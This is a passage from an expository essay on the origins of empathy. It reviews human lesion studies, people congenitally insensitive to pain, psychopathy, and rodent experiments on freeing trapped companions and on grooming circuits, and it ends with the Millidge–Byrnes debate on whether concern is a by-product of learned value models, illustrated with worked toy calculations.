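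When the stranger stood to gain, the ventromedial patients earned about a quarter less than either comparison group. When they worked for themselves, they earned about as much as the others. The choices fitted a simple model,

value of working = reward − K × effort²,

where a higher K means that effort puts a person off more. Each participant had one K for themselves and another for the stranger. For the stranger, K was on average 2.18 times as high in the ventromedial patients as in patients with damage elsewhere, while for themselves the two groups had almost the same K.

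Suppose the effort of a particular squeeze for a stranger lowers the value of an offer by 2 credits for a comparison patient and by about 4.4 for a ventromedial patient. If the offer is 4 credits, squeezing is worth 2 credits to the comparison patient, who chooses it over the 1 credit for resting. Squeezing is worth about −0.4 credits to the ventromedial patient, who rests.

The ventromedial patients also tried less hard after they had agreed to help. They squeezed hard enough on 95% of the trials for themselves but only 87% of those for the stranger, while healthy people managed about 97% for both. This task is a better measure of concern than a questionnaire, because the patients could easily have done the work and the stranger lost money when they didn't.

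Patients with damage near the midline of the region were less willing to help and more willing to work for themselves, while those with damage further to the side were more willing to help than other ventromedial patients. Lockwood and colleagues' results are good evidence that the region affects how people weigh another's benefit against their own effort, but they do not point to a single centre for caring.

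The same research group then studied how people learn to benefit others. In *Ventromedial prefrontal cortex lesions disrupt learning to reward others*, Gueguen, Cutler and colleagues (2025) asked 28 patients with ventromedial prefrontal damage, 21 with damage elsewhere and 124 healthy people to choose between paired symbols. One symbol in each pair won points 75% of the time and the other 25%. The points became money for the participant in some rounds, for a stranger in others, and for no one in the rest.

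When the stranger benefited, the ventromedial patients picked the better symbol only 57% of the time, which was not reliably above chance. They did better when nobody benefited, so they could still learn. Their α for good outcomes was lower when they chose for the stranger than when they chose for nobody, and their α for bad outcomes was higher when they chose for the stranger than when they chose for themselves. Even the better symbol loses a quarter of the time, so people who learn too little from its wins and too much from its losses will keep abandoning it. The learning problem was associated with damage to the subgenual anterior cingulate cortex, a small area near the midline.

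However, these patients also learned no better for themselves than for nobody, whereas both comparison groups did. The damage may have weakened the effect of anyone's reward on learning, not just a stranger's. Gueguen and colleagues also found that the patients rated their own empathy about as highly as other people rated theirs. Patients may lack insight into how they have changed. *Empathy in Adults with Acquired Brain Injury* reports this as one suggested reason why some studies of brain injury find no loss of empathy.

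On the card task used by Scheffer's team, 13 patients with ventromedial damage chose to write about a child's feelings 47% of the time, compared with 44% for 13 patients with damage elsewhere and 37% for 16 healthy people. None of the differences was reliable. This need not contradict Lockwood's findings, because someone can be willing to think about a stranger's feelings and still not squeeze a handle for the stranger's benefit. Scheffer and colleagues add that patients with ventromedial damage often do well in structured laboratory tasks but fail to act appropriately in ordinary life.

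### From damage to innateness

People sometimes take findings like these as evidence that empathy is inborn. The argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Damage to a particular region impairs empathy and leaves other abilities intact.
2. The region is therefore specialised for empathy.
3. A specialised region must have inherited its function.
4. Empathy is therefore innate.

The third step is false. A stroke at the back of the left hemisphere can leave an adult able to speak, see and write, but unable to read what he has just written, even though reading is a learned ability. The scans of six-year-olds showed a patch of cortex coming to specialise in letters as the children learned to read. After a lifetime of practice, an adult may depend on that patch as completely as on anything present from birth. If Nora learned to link screams with distress, those links must also be somewhere in her brain,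 and a stroke could destroy them.

The second step is also weak. A patient may stop responding to others because she no longer hears the emotion in their voices, because she is less willing to make an effort, or because rewards no longer guide her learning. In each case the damage impairs empathy, but the damaged region has a more general function.

None of this shows that empathy is learned. Heyes would expect weaker contagion after damage to learned links, and Preston and de Waal would expect the same after damage to an inherited mechanism. The evidence also fits both Millidge's and Byrnes's accounts. In Millidge's account, ventromedial damage could disrupt the learned values that extend from oneself to others. In Byrnes's, it could disrupt the learned concepts and plans through which an inborn drive affects behaviour. None of these studies concerns damage to the hypothalamus or brainstem,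 where Byrnes locates the drive. A patient who lost all concern for others after a small injury to the hypothalamus, but could still learn and understand people normally, would be much better evidence for his account.

Damage early in life bears more directly on the question, because it occurs before a child has had much chance to learn. In 1999, Anderson and colleagues linked early prefrontal damage to impaired social and moral behaviour. In 2006, they reported problems with emotion and everyday behaviour after ventromedial damage in childhood as well as in adulthood. But an early injury could cause the same problems whether it destroyed an inherited mechanism for empathy or the tissue a child would have used to learn empathy.

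Recovery might be more informative. If a child lost the usual region in infancy and another part of the cortex took over its role in empathy, that would favour general-purpose learning, though developing brains may also relocate inherited functions. Conversely, Heyes would find it hard to explain a child who never became distressed by other people's distress, despite learning other associations at a normal rate, recognising faces and voices, and having plenty of experiences that paired her own distress with theirs.

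### People who have never felt pain

A few people are born unable to feel pain. They can burn a hand on a stove without noticing, so they have no experience of pain to associate with the sight of a burn or to generalize to other people. If empathy for pain requires having felt pain, these people should lack that empathy.

Nicolas Danziger and colleagues scanned 13 people who had never felt pain while they saw others in pain. Their insula and anterior mid-cingulate cortex responded, according to Jarrett (2009) in *The empathic powers of those who can't feel pain*. *Walking a fine line* adds that participants who scored higher on an emotional empathy questionnaire had stronger responses in the ventromedial prefrontal and anterior cingulate cortex. When they looked at faces in pain, their scores correlated with activity further back in the cingulate.

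Learned matching could still explain these findings, though they seem at first to be a serious problem for it. These people have never felt pain, but they have been frightened, sick, lonely and sad, and they have seen how alarmed their parents were whenever they hurt themselves. These experiences could easily make the sight of an injury distressing to them, and by Millidge's account could also give it a negative value. The findings are therefore good evidence that a person can respond to pain in others without having felt it, but they don't show whether the person needs some experience of distress.

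Defenders of an inherited mechanism also face difficulties. The people in Danziger's study, who developed without pain, can't feel the pain of a burn when they see one, so their response doesn't strictly match the burned person's. It might be a more general distress. *Hypnotic analgesia reduces brain responses to pain seen in others* mentions another proposal, that the response only signals that something important is happening. Danziger's participants also used additional prefrontal regions, perhaps because they had to reason their way to an understanding that others reach more directly. A brain that develops without pain may use these regions in an unusual way.

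These people had activity in the insula and cingulate without ever having felt pain, whereas the patient who had lost much of those regions still felt it. This is another reason not to treat overlapping scans as proof of a shared feeling. In people who do feel pain, though, the brain's responses to their own pain and to other people's are connected. The title of the hypnosis study indicates that hypnosis that relieved people's own pain also reduced their brains' responses to the pain of others. Claus Lamm's team found much the same with a sham painkiller, and according to the National Academies, a drug that blocks the brain's opioid system cancelled the effect.

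### Psychopathy

Psychopathy is a personality disorder whose main features include callousness, shallow emotion and a readiness to exploit people. It is probably the closest real example of the skilled torturer. According to *Neuroscience, Empathy, and Violent Crime in an Incarcerated Population*, people with the disorder can have impaired affective empathy but intact cognitive empathy.

Autism is often described as the reverse, with cognitive empathy impaired and affective empathy preserved. This looks like another double dissociation, but Damian Milton, an autistic researcher at the University of Kent, warned the National Academies workshop against attributing the whole problem to autistic people. Non-autistic people also misread the emotions of autistic people, so an autistic person's low score on an empathy test may partly reflect a mismatch with the people who designed it.

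The weak response to distress in psychopathy can change. Valeria Gazzola, a neuroscientist at the University of Amsterdam, told the workshop that people with psychopathy had less activity than other people in brain circuits related to empathy when they watched emotional scenes, but could increase it when asked. Scheffer and colleagues interpret such findings as evidence of a lack of motivation to empathize rather than a lack of ability. This is plausible, but an increase in brain activity doesn't prove that the viewers shared the feeling, let alone that they wanted to help. Paying closer attention to the screen, or imagining their own hand being hurt, might produce the same increase.

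Flom and Saudino's study of young children suggests that genes contribute to callousness. Supporters of an inherited matching mechanism can argue that callous children inherited a weak version of it. These children may still be good at working out what people think, so a general failure to learn about others is unlikely to explain their callousness. The response to instructions is consistent with this view, since a weak mechanism may work better when a person concentrates.

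Heyes can explain the same facts with ordinary learning. A child may inherit little interest in faces and so get fewer good pairings, as in the earlier example of the twins. Some evidence suggests that such attention matters. Tobias Grossmann of the University of Virginia reported at the workshop that infants who looked more at fearful faces were more likely to help at 14 months.

A child might also inherit a weak sense of fear. Milder distress in the child should lower λ, the learning rule's ceiling on a link's strength. If λ is 0.3 instead of 1 and α is 0.2, sixteen pairings raise the link from a frightened face to distress to only 0.29, compared with 0.97 for other children, and more pairings can't raise it above 0.3.

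Byrnes's account also fits. A person with a weak social drive could understand other people's feelings very well and have no particular wish to improve them. This case is harder for Millidge to explain, because someone who dislikes his own pain and represents other people's accurately might seem to have everything spillover requires. Millidge could reply that people differ in how much their representations of themselves and others overlap, or in how quickly they learn that another person's pain doesn't harm them.

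Researchers could begin to separate these explanations by following children from families with a history of callous traits, starting in infancy. They would need to measure how much each baby looks at faces, how strongly it reacts when it is frightened itself, and how quickly it learns unrelated associations, and then see whether these differences account for how readily the child later becomes distressed when others are. If they did, Heyes's explanation would be considerably more plausible. If some children had normal scores on all three measures and still barely reacted to a crying playmate, they would be more likely to have inherited a specifically social difference.

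## Helping behaviour and social circuits in rodents

Following such children would take decades, and researchers could only observe how they turned out. With rats and mice, researchers can choose which animals a pup grows up with, including the mother that nurses it. They can also use optogenetics to control one type of brain cell at a time, by giving those cells a gene for a light-sensitive protein and then switching them on or off with light from an optical fibre. Unlike the drug that Carrillo's team used, light can silence one type of cell without affecting neighbouring cells of other types. Rodents also do things that look like helping, so researchers can use these methods to study concern as well as contagion.

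### Rats that free a trapped companion

In the best-known experiment, Ben-Ami Bartal, Decety and Mason put a rat in an arena with its cagemate, which was shut in a narrow tube (*Helping a cagemate in need*, 2011). The free rat could open the tube by tipping its door over, which took some force. Each pair had one session a day for twelve days. If the free rat hadn't opened the door by a set time, the experimenter opened it halfway, because in preliminary tests some rats that failed early on had given up.

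Of 30 rats with a cagemate trapped in a tube, 23 learned to open the door, including all six females and 17 of the 24 males. Only 5 of 40 rats did so in the control conditions, where the tube held a toy rat or was empty, in one condition with the cagemate loose behind a screen. Learning took about a week, after which the rats usually opened the door within minutes of the start of a session. At first they froze when the door fell, but later they didn't, apparently because they had come to expect it.

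The team also gave nine rats a choice of two tubes, one holding the cagemate and the other five chocolate chips. In the second half of the experiment, the rats opened both equally quickly. They ate 3.5 chips on average and the freed cagemate ate the rest, while rats given chocolate and an empty tube ate 4.8. The rats may not have shared the chips deliberately, since the cagemate may have reached them first. *Animal empathy reconsidered* adapts this experiment into a hypothetical case in which a hungry rat frees its companion before going for the chocolate, a stronger preference than the experiment found.

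Emotional contagion could explain why rats free a trapped companion even if they feel no concern for it. If the trapped rat's distress spreads to the free one, the free rat may open the door to relieve its own distress. Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues accept this possibility and conclude that rats act to end distress, "either their own or that of the trapped rat". An experiment could separate these motives by adding a side room where the free rat could no longer see, hear or smell its companion. A rat that only wanted relief could go there instead of opening the door.

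### Help or company

Rats might also open the door because they want company. To test this, Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues took nine rats that had learned the task and changed the tube so that it opened into a separate arena, where the released cagemate could not join the free rat. The rats kept opening the door for a cagemate for about four weeks, but they gradually stopped opening an empty tube. Rats that started with the empty tube began opening the door again once it held a cagemate.

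This is good evidence that the rats weren't acting only for immediate contact. But all nine had spent their first twelve days in the original arena, where opening the door brought the two rats together. The sight of a trapped cagemate may have become a cue to repeat an action that used to be rewarded with contact. Four weeks is a long time for such a habit to last without reward, but a stronger experiment would use rats that had never gained contact by opening the door.

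In *Female rats release a trapped cagemate following shaping of the door opening*, Blystad, Andersen and Johansen (2019) trained rats to open a tube's door before trapping a cagemate inside. These rats freed their cagemates sooner than rats in earlier research, so much of the week-long delay in the original study was probably time spent learning how the door worked. They also opened the door faster and more often for a cagemate than for an empty tube, but rats seeking company would do the same, so this result doesn't settle whether they acted out of empathy.

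Results from one rodent species may not hold for another. *Rescue-like Behaviour in Mice is Mediated by Their Interest in the Restraint* attributes similar behaviour in mice to interest in the tube itself. This does not explain the rats' behaviour well, because they mostly ignored an empty tube.

Rats sometimes help other rats that aren't trapped. In *Prosocial Choice in Rats Depends on Food-Seeking Behavior Displayed by Recipients* (2015), Márquez and colleagues put two rats in neighbouring T-shaped mazes and let one control access to the food in both. That rat could go to one side of its maze to get food only for itself, or to the other side to get food for both. Its own reward was the same either way, and it usually chose the side that fed both.

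The rats' preference for feeding a partner depended on the partner trying to reach the food and then getting it. The choosing rat therefore responded to what its partner did, and perhaps to what its partner wanted. But the two rats also investigated each other more on the selfish trials, which Márquez and colleagues think may have influenced the choices. A rat that disliked being investigated by a hungry partner could learn to feed it to avoid the attention. And because the choosing rat gave up nothing by feeding its partner, the experiment can't measure how much a rat would give up for another.

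### Rats raised by another strain

Rats do not free every trapped rat, whatever their motive for opening the door. In *Pro-social behavior in rats is modulated by social experience*, Ben-Ami Bartal, Rodgers and colleagues (2014) investigated whether genes or experience determine which rats they help. Every free rat was a white Sprague-Dawley male, and the trapped rat was either another white rat or a black-and-white Long-Evans. To count as having learned to open the door, a rat had to do so at least three times, including on two consecutive days.

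| White rat's companions before the test | Trapped rat | Rats that learned to free it |
|---|---|---|
| White rats | White cagemate | 6 of 8 |
| White rats | White stranger | 10 of 12 |
| White rats | Black-and-white stranger | 4 of 16 |
| A black-and-white cagemate | The same cagemate | 5 of 7 |
| A black-and-white rat for two weeks, then a white one | Black-and-white stranger | 8 of 12 |
| Black-and-white rats from birth | Black-and-white stranger | 5 of 8 |
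| Black-and-white rats from birth | White stranger | 1 of 8 |

White rats helped white strangers as readily as their own cagemates but rarely helped black-and-white strangers. Living with one black-and-white cagemate for two weeks led most of them to help strangers of that strain too, so the preference for their own kind may not be inborn.

For the last two groups, the team moved pairs of white pups into black-and-white litters within a day or so of birth. They removed one of each pair after about six days, so most of the pups never saw another white rat until the test at two months old. When the trapped rat was white, only one of eight learned to free it. That rat had spent the longest with another white pup, and was the only one whose eyes were open for any of that time.

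Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues report p = 0.04 for the difference between the two fostered groups, but Fisher's exact test, which is better suited to groups this small, gives about 0.12. A comparison with ordinary white rats is more convincing. Ten of 12 ordinary white rats freed a white stranger, compared with one of eight fostered rats, and the same test gives about 0.005. However, fostering itself may have affected the rats. They were more anxious than the others, spending 33 seconds of every minute in the corners of an open arena instead of 25, and those that learned to open the door took longer to do so. The team had no comparison group of white pups fostered by other white mothers. Most of the fostered rats did free black-and-white strangers, though, so fostering didn't abolish helping.

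The experiments are strong evidence against an inherited rule that makes rats help their own strain regardless of experience. Rats could still inherit a rule to help animals like those they have lived with. In the wild, where rats usually live among relatives, this rule would lead them to help mostly kin. The experiments also don't test whether rats must learn to help at all, as distinct from learning whom to help, because every rat in the study grew up with company.

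It is also unclear whether living with rats of a strain makes a rat care about that strain or only stops it from being afraid of them. Rats that failed to open the door spent less time near the tube and fought more with the other rat once it was out, which fits either explanation.

Millidge's spillover account predicts more concern for those who resemble the observer. But white rats fostered with black-and-white rats generally left white strangers trapped in the tube, even though they resembled the strangers in body and genes. Millidge could reply that the resemblance has to exist in the rat's own representations, and that a rat that has known only black-and-white companions may class itself with them.

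Age may also affect helping. *In search of prosociality in rodents*, a review of 80 studies, found only one that compared adolescent rats with adults. The adolescents freed trapped rats more quickly and consistently and, unlike the adults, did not favour their own group. If other laboratories confirm this, rats may start out willing to help any rat and become more selective as they grow up.

### Growing up alone

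Mice respond to a stressed companion by grooming it. In *Adolescent Social Isolation Induces Persistent Impairments in Emotional Discrimination and Helping Behavior*, Lee, Lu and Zuo (2026) kept some mice alone from weaning, at three weeks old, until adulthood. They then introduced each mouse to a stranger that had just spent half an hour confined in a small tube. The isolated mice sniffed the stranger as much as other mice did, but every one of them groomed it less than any mouse raised in company did. Given a choice between a stressed mouse and a calm one, mice raised in company spent longer with the stressed one, while the isolated mice showed no preference.

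Two weeks alone straight after weaning had the same effects, and two months of later company did not reverse them. Mice that spent two weeks alone as adults could still tell stressed mice from calm ones, but no longer groomed stressed mice more than calm ones. Mice, like people, can therefore notice distress without responding to it.

The adolescent results show that mice need early company to comfort others, but not why. Young mice may learn from their companions what stress looks and smells like, as Heyes would expect. Alternatively, an inherited mechanism may need ordinary social contact to mature, or isolation may do broader harm.

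More specific experience has a smaller effect. Yuhan Sun, Hong and Wu (2026), in *Experience-dependent modulation of prosocial touch in mice*, stressed male mice, then allowed some of them physical contact with a companion and separated the rest from theirs with a wire mesh. The 24 mice that had contact later groomed a different stressed mouse more than the other 20 did. Among mice tested with their original companion, those that had received more grooming also gave more. Female mice showed no such effect.

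Earlier practice at comforting others did not increase grooming, which Yuhan Sun's team considers consistent with a largely innate behaviour. This is weak evidence because mothers and littermates groom young mice, so these animals could have learned a good deal before the experiment started.

### Turning comfort on and off

In *Neural control of affiliative touch in prosocial interaction*, Wu, Dang and colleagues (2021) traced part of the circuit for comforting to the medial amygdala. Cells there respond differently to stressed and unstressed mice, and their activity also reflects when the mouse is grooming another. A small group of inhibitory cells in this region produces tachykinin, a signalling molecule, and connects to the medial preoptic area at the front of the hypothalamus. When the team silenced tachykinin cells with light, mice naturally groomed stressed partners less. When they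 activated the inhibitory tachykinin cells, or just their connections to the preoptic area, mice started to groom their partners.

These experiments show that the cells help cause the behaviour. But activating them also made mice groom unstressed partners, though less than stressed ones, so mice can perform the comforting action without a distressed partner. Mice also groomed companions that had been through prolonged, repeated stress for about as long as unstressed ones (about 11 seconds on average, against 9). Each group had only eight mice, and they varied a lot, but the result would make sense if grooming depends on a signal of recent stress rather than on how badly off the other mouse is.

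In the same region, activating inhibitory cells that lack tachykinin instead produced attacks and hardly any grooming. When a mixture of both kinds was gently stimulated for 15 seconds at a time, mice groomed a stressed, familiar partner for about 5 seconds and never attacked it. With an unfamiliar intruder, the same stimulation produced about 2 seconds of grooming and 3 of attack. The cells' effect therefore depends partly on which other mouse is present.

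In *An amygdala-to-hypothalamus circuit for social reward*, Hu, Zuo and colleagues (2021) found that a pathway between the same two regions makes social contact itself rewarding. This brings back the objection to the trapped-rat experiments, because a mouse might approach a stressed companion partly for the pleasure of touching it.

In a 2026 *Nature* paper, Fangmiao Sun, Hong and colleagues reported that the circuits mice use to look after pups also drive them to comfort distressed adults, according to UCLA Health. An abstract of a talk at Peking University gives more detail. Mice that were more parental also groomed stressed adults more. The two behaviours used partly overlapping groups of preoptic cells, and these cells affected both. Both behaviours also required dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens, a region important for reward. The overlap fits Preston and de Waal's view that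 empathy has roots in parental care, but it doesn't show that animals inherit a matching mechanism.

### Unresponsive companions

Two papers published in *Science* in February 2025 describe behaviour closer to first aid. *Reviving-like prosocial behavior in response to unconscious or dead conspecifics in rodents* (Wenjian Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that mice sniffed and groomed an unconscious or dead companion, then bit its mouth and pulled its tongue. They pulled the tongue in more than half of cases, according to Smithsonian magazine, and when they could choose between an anaesthetised cagemate and an active mouse, they spent most of their time with the cagemate. If the researchers put an object in the unconscious mouse's mouth, the other mouse usually took it out, Scientific American reports. The team also ran experiments to rule out curiosity and a desire for company as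 explanations.

The other paper, *A neural basis for prosocial behavior toward unresponsive individuals* by Fangmiao Sun, Wu and Hong, found that such attention helped the companion recover sooner. It also found that the medial amygdala detects when a companion is unresponsive and drives grooming of the companion's head.

The behaviour clearly helps the unconscious mouse, but we can't infer from this what the helper is trying to do. Arakawa (2025), in *Interpreting mouse's intention from analysis of prosocial behavior*, warns against reading human intentions into it. A mouse could inherit a fixed routine of sniffing, licking and biting in response to a motionless companion, and the routine could clear an airway even if the mouse has no concept of one. Mice do the same to companions that are already dead, which hints at such a routine, although a person may also try to revive somebody before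 realising it is too late.

Helping may also relieve the helper's own distress. In *Distinct oxytocin signaling pathways synergistically mediate rescue-like behavior in mice*, mice became distressed when they met an anaesthetised companion, and their stress fell as they tried to rouse it. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Mice Exhibit Altruistic Rescue Behavior Driven by Oxytocin* (2025) calls the behaviour instinctive because the mice had no training or external reward. But relief from distress can be a reward, and mice that were not trained in the laboratory could still have learned in the home cage.

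### Fighting and watching fights

The strongest sign that genes can link what a rodent sees to what it does comes from research on aggression. In *Hypothalamic neurons that mirror aggression* (2023), Taehong Yang and colleagues studied cells in the ventromedial hypothalamus of male mice. *Scientists discover mirror neurons in mice and find they're tuned to aggression* (Bai, 2023) reports that nearly the same set of cells was active when a mouse fought and when it watched through a transparent divider as other mice fought. Smell triggered the cells in fighters, but in observers they depended on sight and stopped responding when the mouse turned away or the lights went out.

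These cells also influence aggression. When the team inhibited them, mice made a third as many attacks and threats as usual. When the team activated them, mice attacked male intruders three times as often, attacked females, and threatened their own reflections.

The cells responded to fights even in mice that had never fought or seen a fight. This is a real difficulty for the idea that all mirror neurons come from association, because these mice had apparently had no chance to link the sight of a fight with fighting. The evidence is not conclusive, though, because any mouse not raised alone has pushed and scrambled among its littermates, and may have learned the link that way. The cells did not respond to sniffing, grooming or wheel-running, but a fight is also more exciting than any of these, so the comparison can't show that the cells respond specifically to aggression.

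Researchers disagree about whether to call these cells mirror neurons. Bodemeier Loayza Careaga's *Mouse Brain Cells Activate When They Witness a Fight* reports an outside researcher's view that this part of the hypothalamus mainly generates behaviour, while mirroring is a cognitive ability. The Transmitter's *Cracking the neural code for emotional states* describes evidence that hypothalamic cells track the intensity and duration of an emotional state instead of simply switching behaviours on. If so, watching a fight may put a mouse into a mildly aggressive state, which would be a kind of contagion, but Yang's team did not examine how watching affected the observers. Even an inherited link of this sort would spread anger between mice without making them feel sorry for the loser.

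### From mouse circuits to concern

Experiments like these establish that particular types of cell, identifiable by the genes they use, drive particular social acts, but they do not show that any cells represent another animal's welfare. A circuit that detects the smell of a stressed mouse and triggers grooming would produce much of the behaviour that Wu's team saw without representing how that mouse is faring.

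The rats that opened tubes are more interesting in this respect because mice groom and attack naturally, but a rat has to learn to open a door. An animal that learns a new action for its result must find something about that result rewarding. Researchers could silence the corresponding amygdala cells in rats that had already learned to free a companion, and see whether they stopped opening the door. They could also free the companion another way and leave the smell of its stress in the tube. A rat that cared about its companion should then leave the door closed.

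Humans also have a hypothalamus and an amygdala. Nirao Shah, who led the work on aggression, suggests that we may have the same fight-mirroring neurons because the hypothalamus is so ancient, but nobody has shown this. SM showed concern for others despite damage to both amygdalae, so we should also be cautious about assuming that the comforting circuit works the same way in humans. The triggers probably differ too. The smell of a stressed companion is enough to make a mouse groom it more, but a similar circuit in Nora would have to respond to something like Sam's scream or the look on his face.

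## Concern for others as a by-product of learned value

A rat could find it rewarding to free a companion trapped in a tube without having inherited a drive to help. The rat has been squeezed and frightened itself, and has learned to dislike those experiences. If that dislike extends to other rats' experiences, the rat will want its companion out for much the same reason it would want to get out itself. Beren Millidge thinks concern for others starts this way in people and in mammals generally.

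### From one's own pain to someone else's

The argument in *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* has five steps.

1. The brain's reward signals are few and simple, while the situations it can represent are practically unlimited. Nobody can experience the reward that goes with each of them.
2. The brain therefore learns a value model that predicts reward from its picture of the situation. The model can score situations the person has never met, including those that the person only imagines while making plans.
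3. The picture comes from a world model, which the cortex builds by learning to predict what the senses will pick up. An efficient world model represents "I am hurt" and "you are hurt" in similar ways, because a separate set of concepts for other people would take at least twice the storage and twice the data.
4. A value model that generalizes smoothly gives similar scores to similar representations.
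5. So someone who has learned that being hurt is bad will also score another person's injury as bad, and will want to prevent it, even if the reward function responds only to the person's own body.

The first two steps are uncontroversial. The emotional mirror neurons that Carrillo and colleagues found in rats support the third, but their decoder results are hard to reconcile with the fourth. Spillover is supposed to go from an animal's own pain to another's, but the decoder they trained on the rats' own pain could not estimate how badly the other rat was hurt. That decoder used four cells, and a value model may draw on many more, but the overlap could still be smaller than Millidge's argument requires.

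Millidge explains contagion by a similar error in a separate system. He thinks the amygdala and the areas connected to it learn to predict when the body will need to flinch, fight or brace for pain. Sam's burn is similar enough to Nora's own past burns that these areas make her flinch. Millidge considers his account close to Preston and de Waal's theory, except that in his, no special mechanism for empathy had to evolve.

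### Similarity, species and model size

If concern depends on overlapping representations, it should increase with similarity. Millidge points out that people empathize more with members of their own group and with species closely related to us. The blog post *neural correlates of vicarious reward* (2009) cites a brain-scanning experiment modelled on a game show, in which viewers' pleasure at seeing a contestant win depended on how similar the contestant seemed to them.

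These findings fit spillover, but they fit other explanations equally well. The game-show researchers suggested that similarity triggers responses that evolved for relatives. People might also feel more for a chimpanzee than for a fish simply because the faces and cries of species closely related to us are easier to read, so we can tell when the chimpanzee is suffering. The fostered white rats that left white strangers in the tube are harder to explain on Millidge's account. Testing whether they classed themselves with black-and-white rats would require a way to measure how a rat represents itself.

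Millidge also predicts that nearly all mammals, and birds too, will show some empathy, because their brains combine simple built-in rewards with a general learning system. He cites rats that stop pulling a lever for food when doing so shocks another rat. A reader of Byrnes's reply to Millidge objected that some territorial mammals show no general empathy. Millidge allows for such cases by saying that evolution often suppresses the empathic response, especially towards rivals, but this allowance makes his prediction hard to refute.

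Millidge describes a study of Israeli Jewish and Palestinian Arab adolescents that gives better evidence for a basic response that something else suppresses. Magnetic recordings of their brain activity showed an early response to people from both groups, which then weakened for the other group and grew for their own. Evolution could not have specified who belonged to which group, so the adolescents must have learned whom to exclude. But the early response might only have been alarm, which would make it evidence about contagion or attention instead of concern.

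He expects larger world models and value models to generalize better and so spread concern more widely, but he adds that they might also make finer distinctions, which would reduce spillover. His prediction is therefore compatible with either result.

### Tofu, feta and hugs

Byrnes's reply, *Against empathy-by-default*, begins with the example of tofu and feta, which look similar and can both be eaten with a fork. A child who loves tofu may be delighted at the first sight of feta, but only until they taste it or someone tells them it isn't tofu. Adults have separate opinions about the two.

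When Nora eats tofu, she chews it, tastes it and feels full afterwards, but when she watches her friend Ahmed eat tofu, she tastes nothing and stays hungry. Her world model has to distinguish the two cases to predict this, so her value model has the information it needs to treat them differently. Whenever the value model predicts a reward from watching Ahmed eat, the reward doesn't come, and the prediction error reduces the value it assigns to watching him. Byrnes accepts that spillover happens, but says that it doesn't last five minutes.

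His other example, a baby who likes hugs, is simple enough to work through in numbers. Suppose the baby Nora's value model has three features, hug, self and other. Her own hug is (1, 1, 0) and brings a reward of 1. Sam's hug is (1, 0, 1) and brings her a reward of 0. The model predicts

V = w₁ × hug + w₂ × self + w₃ × other,

where the weights all start at 0. After each hug, every weight changes by

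0.1 × (r − V) × the value of its feature.

At first Nora learns only from her own hugs. "Hug" and "self" always occur together, so they share the credit and the weights approach (0.5, 0.5, 0). She values her own hug at 1. When she first sees Sam get a hug, she values it at 0.5 because of spillover from her own hugs, even though Sam's hugs have never rewarded her.

Sam's hug brings Nora no reward, so the prediction error is −0.5. The weights for "hug" and "other" each fall by 0.05, and the value of Sam's hug falls to 0.4. Each observation removes a fifth of the remaining value, so after n observations it is 0.5 × 0.8ⁿ, which is 0.054 after ten and 0.043 after eleven. Nora now undervalues her own hugs, at about 0.77, but a few more of them correct this. If she keeps learning from both kinds of hug, the weights settle at (⅓, ⅔, −⅓), which values her own hug at 1 and Sam's at 0.

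The starting value of 0.5 depends on what else Nora has experienced. If she has also spent time alone without hugs or rewards, the model learns a value of zero for "self" and attributes all the reward to "hug". The value of Sam's hug then starts at 1 and takes fourteen observations to fall below 0.05. Spillover may therefore start stronger than in the simple example but still fade quickly, because a small child often sees other people get hugs.

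### Rats that watch other rats eat

An experiment with rats shows something very like this correction. In *Observation of reward delivery to a conspecific modulates dopamine release*, Kashtelyan and colleagues (2014) measured dopamine in the ventral striatum, where its release typically rises when an event is better than the animal expected. Each rat could see, hear and smell a neighbour through wire mesh. In blocks of about fifteen trials, a sugar pellet went to the rat, to the neighbour or to an empty box.

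Rats released more dopamine the first time they watched a neighbour get a pellet than when a pellet fell into an empty box. On later trials they released less. Their calls also changed, from the 50-kilohertz calls that rats make in pleasant situations to the 22-kilohertz calls they make in unpleasant ones. Vázquez, Schneider and Roesch (2022), in *Neural signals implicated in the processing of appetitive and aversive events*, suggest that the rats came to understand they would not get the reward.

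Byrnes would expect this at first, but a simple correction should only make the neighbour's pellet as uninteresting as one in an empty box, and the rats seemed to dislike it. They may have been disappointed each time they got no pellet, or felt something like envy. The extra dopamine on the first trial might also have been a response to the novelty of seeing another rat eat.

A later experiment from the same laboratory, *Rat behavior and dopamine release are modulated by conspecific distress*, used a sound to announce a pellet and then a light to show which rat would get it. Dopamine rose at the sound, when the watching rat had an even chance of getting the pellet. When the light showed that the pellet would go to the other rat, dopamine fell straight back to its earlier level. Rats' reward systems can therefore quickly distinguish "for me" from "for you", as the objection requires.

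But the same line of research also found something that the objection doesn't explain. According to Vázquez and colleagues, rats pressed a lever for sugar less often, and more slowly, when pressing it also shocked another rat, though shocks to themselves deterred them far more. One possible reason is that the other rat's squeals and jumps cause contagion, which is itself unpleasant. The observer would then receive a real punishment each time, and the value model would have no error to correct. Concern would last in that case, but only because of whatever keeps the contagion going.

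### How spillover might survive

The table shows what happens to the value of each hug under several proposals for preserving spillover, using the same simple model.

| How Nora learns | Value of her own hug | Value of Sam's hug |
|---|---|---|
| From her own hugs and from watching Sam's | 1 | 0 |
| With a penalty on large weights | 0.625 | 0.125 |
| With learning switched off while she watches Sam | 1 | 0.5 |
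| Where Sam's hugs bring her 0.3 on average | 1 | 0.3 |
| From hugs and burns, without combining "who" and "what" | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The penalty is a form of regularization, which keeps a model simple so that it doesn't fit every detail of its experience. Byrnes raised this possibility himself in the comments on Millidge's essay, without knowing how it would work. In the table, the model minimizes its squared errors on one hug of each kind plus the sum of its squared weights. Some spillover now lasts, because removing it completely would require larger weights. But the penalty also reduces the value of Nora's own hug. If she sees as many of Sam's hugs as she gets herself, no penalty of this sort can keep the value of his above about 0.13, and at that point she values her own at only half its worth. Regularization might therefore leave people with a faint preference for others' happiness, but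 a brain that relied on it for strong concern would badly misjudge its owner's interests.

In the last row, Nora also gets burned, with a reward of −1, and sees Sam get burned, with a reward of 0. If the value model can only add up separate scores for what happened and whom it happened to, no set of weights fits all four events. Its best fit scores every hug at 0.5 and every burn at −0.5, whether it happens to Nora or Sam. Spillover would last as long as the model stayed that simple, but a model that could learn a separate score for "my burn" would remove it. On this point, more capacity would mean less concern, contrary to Millidge's main prediction about model size.

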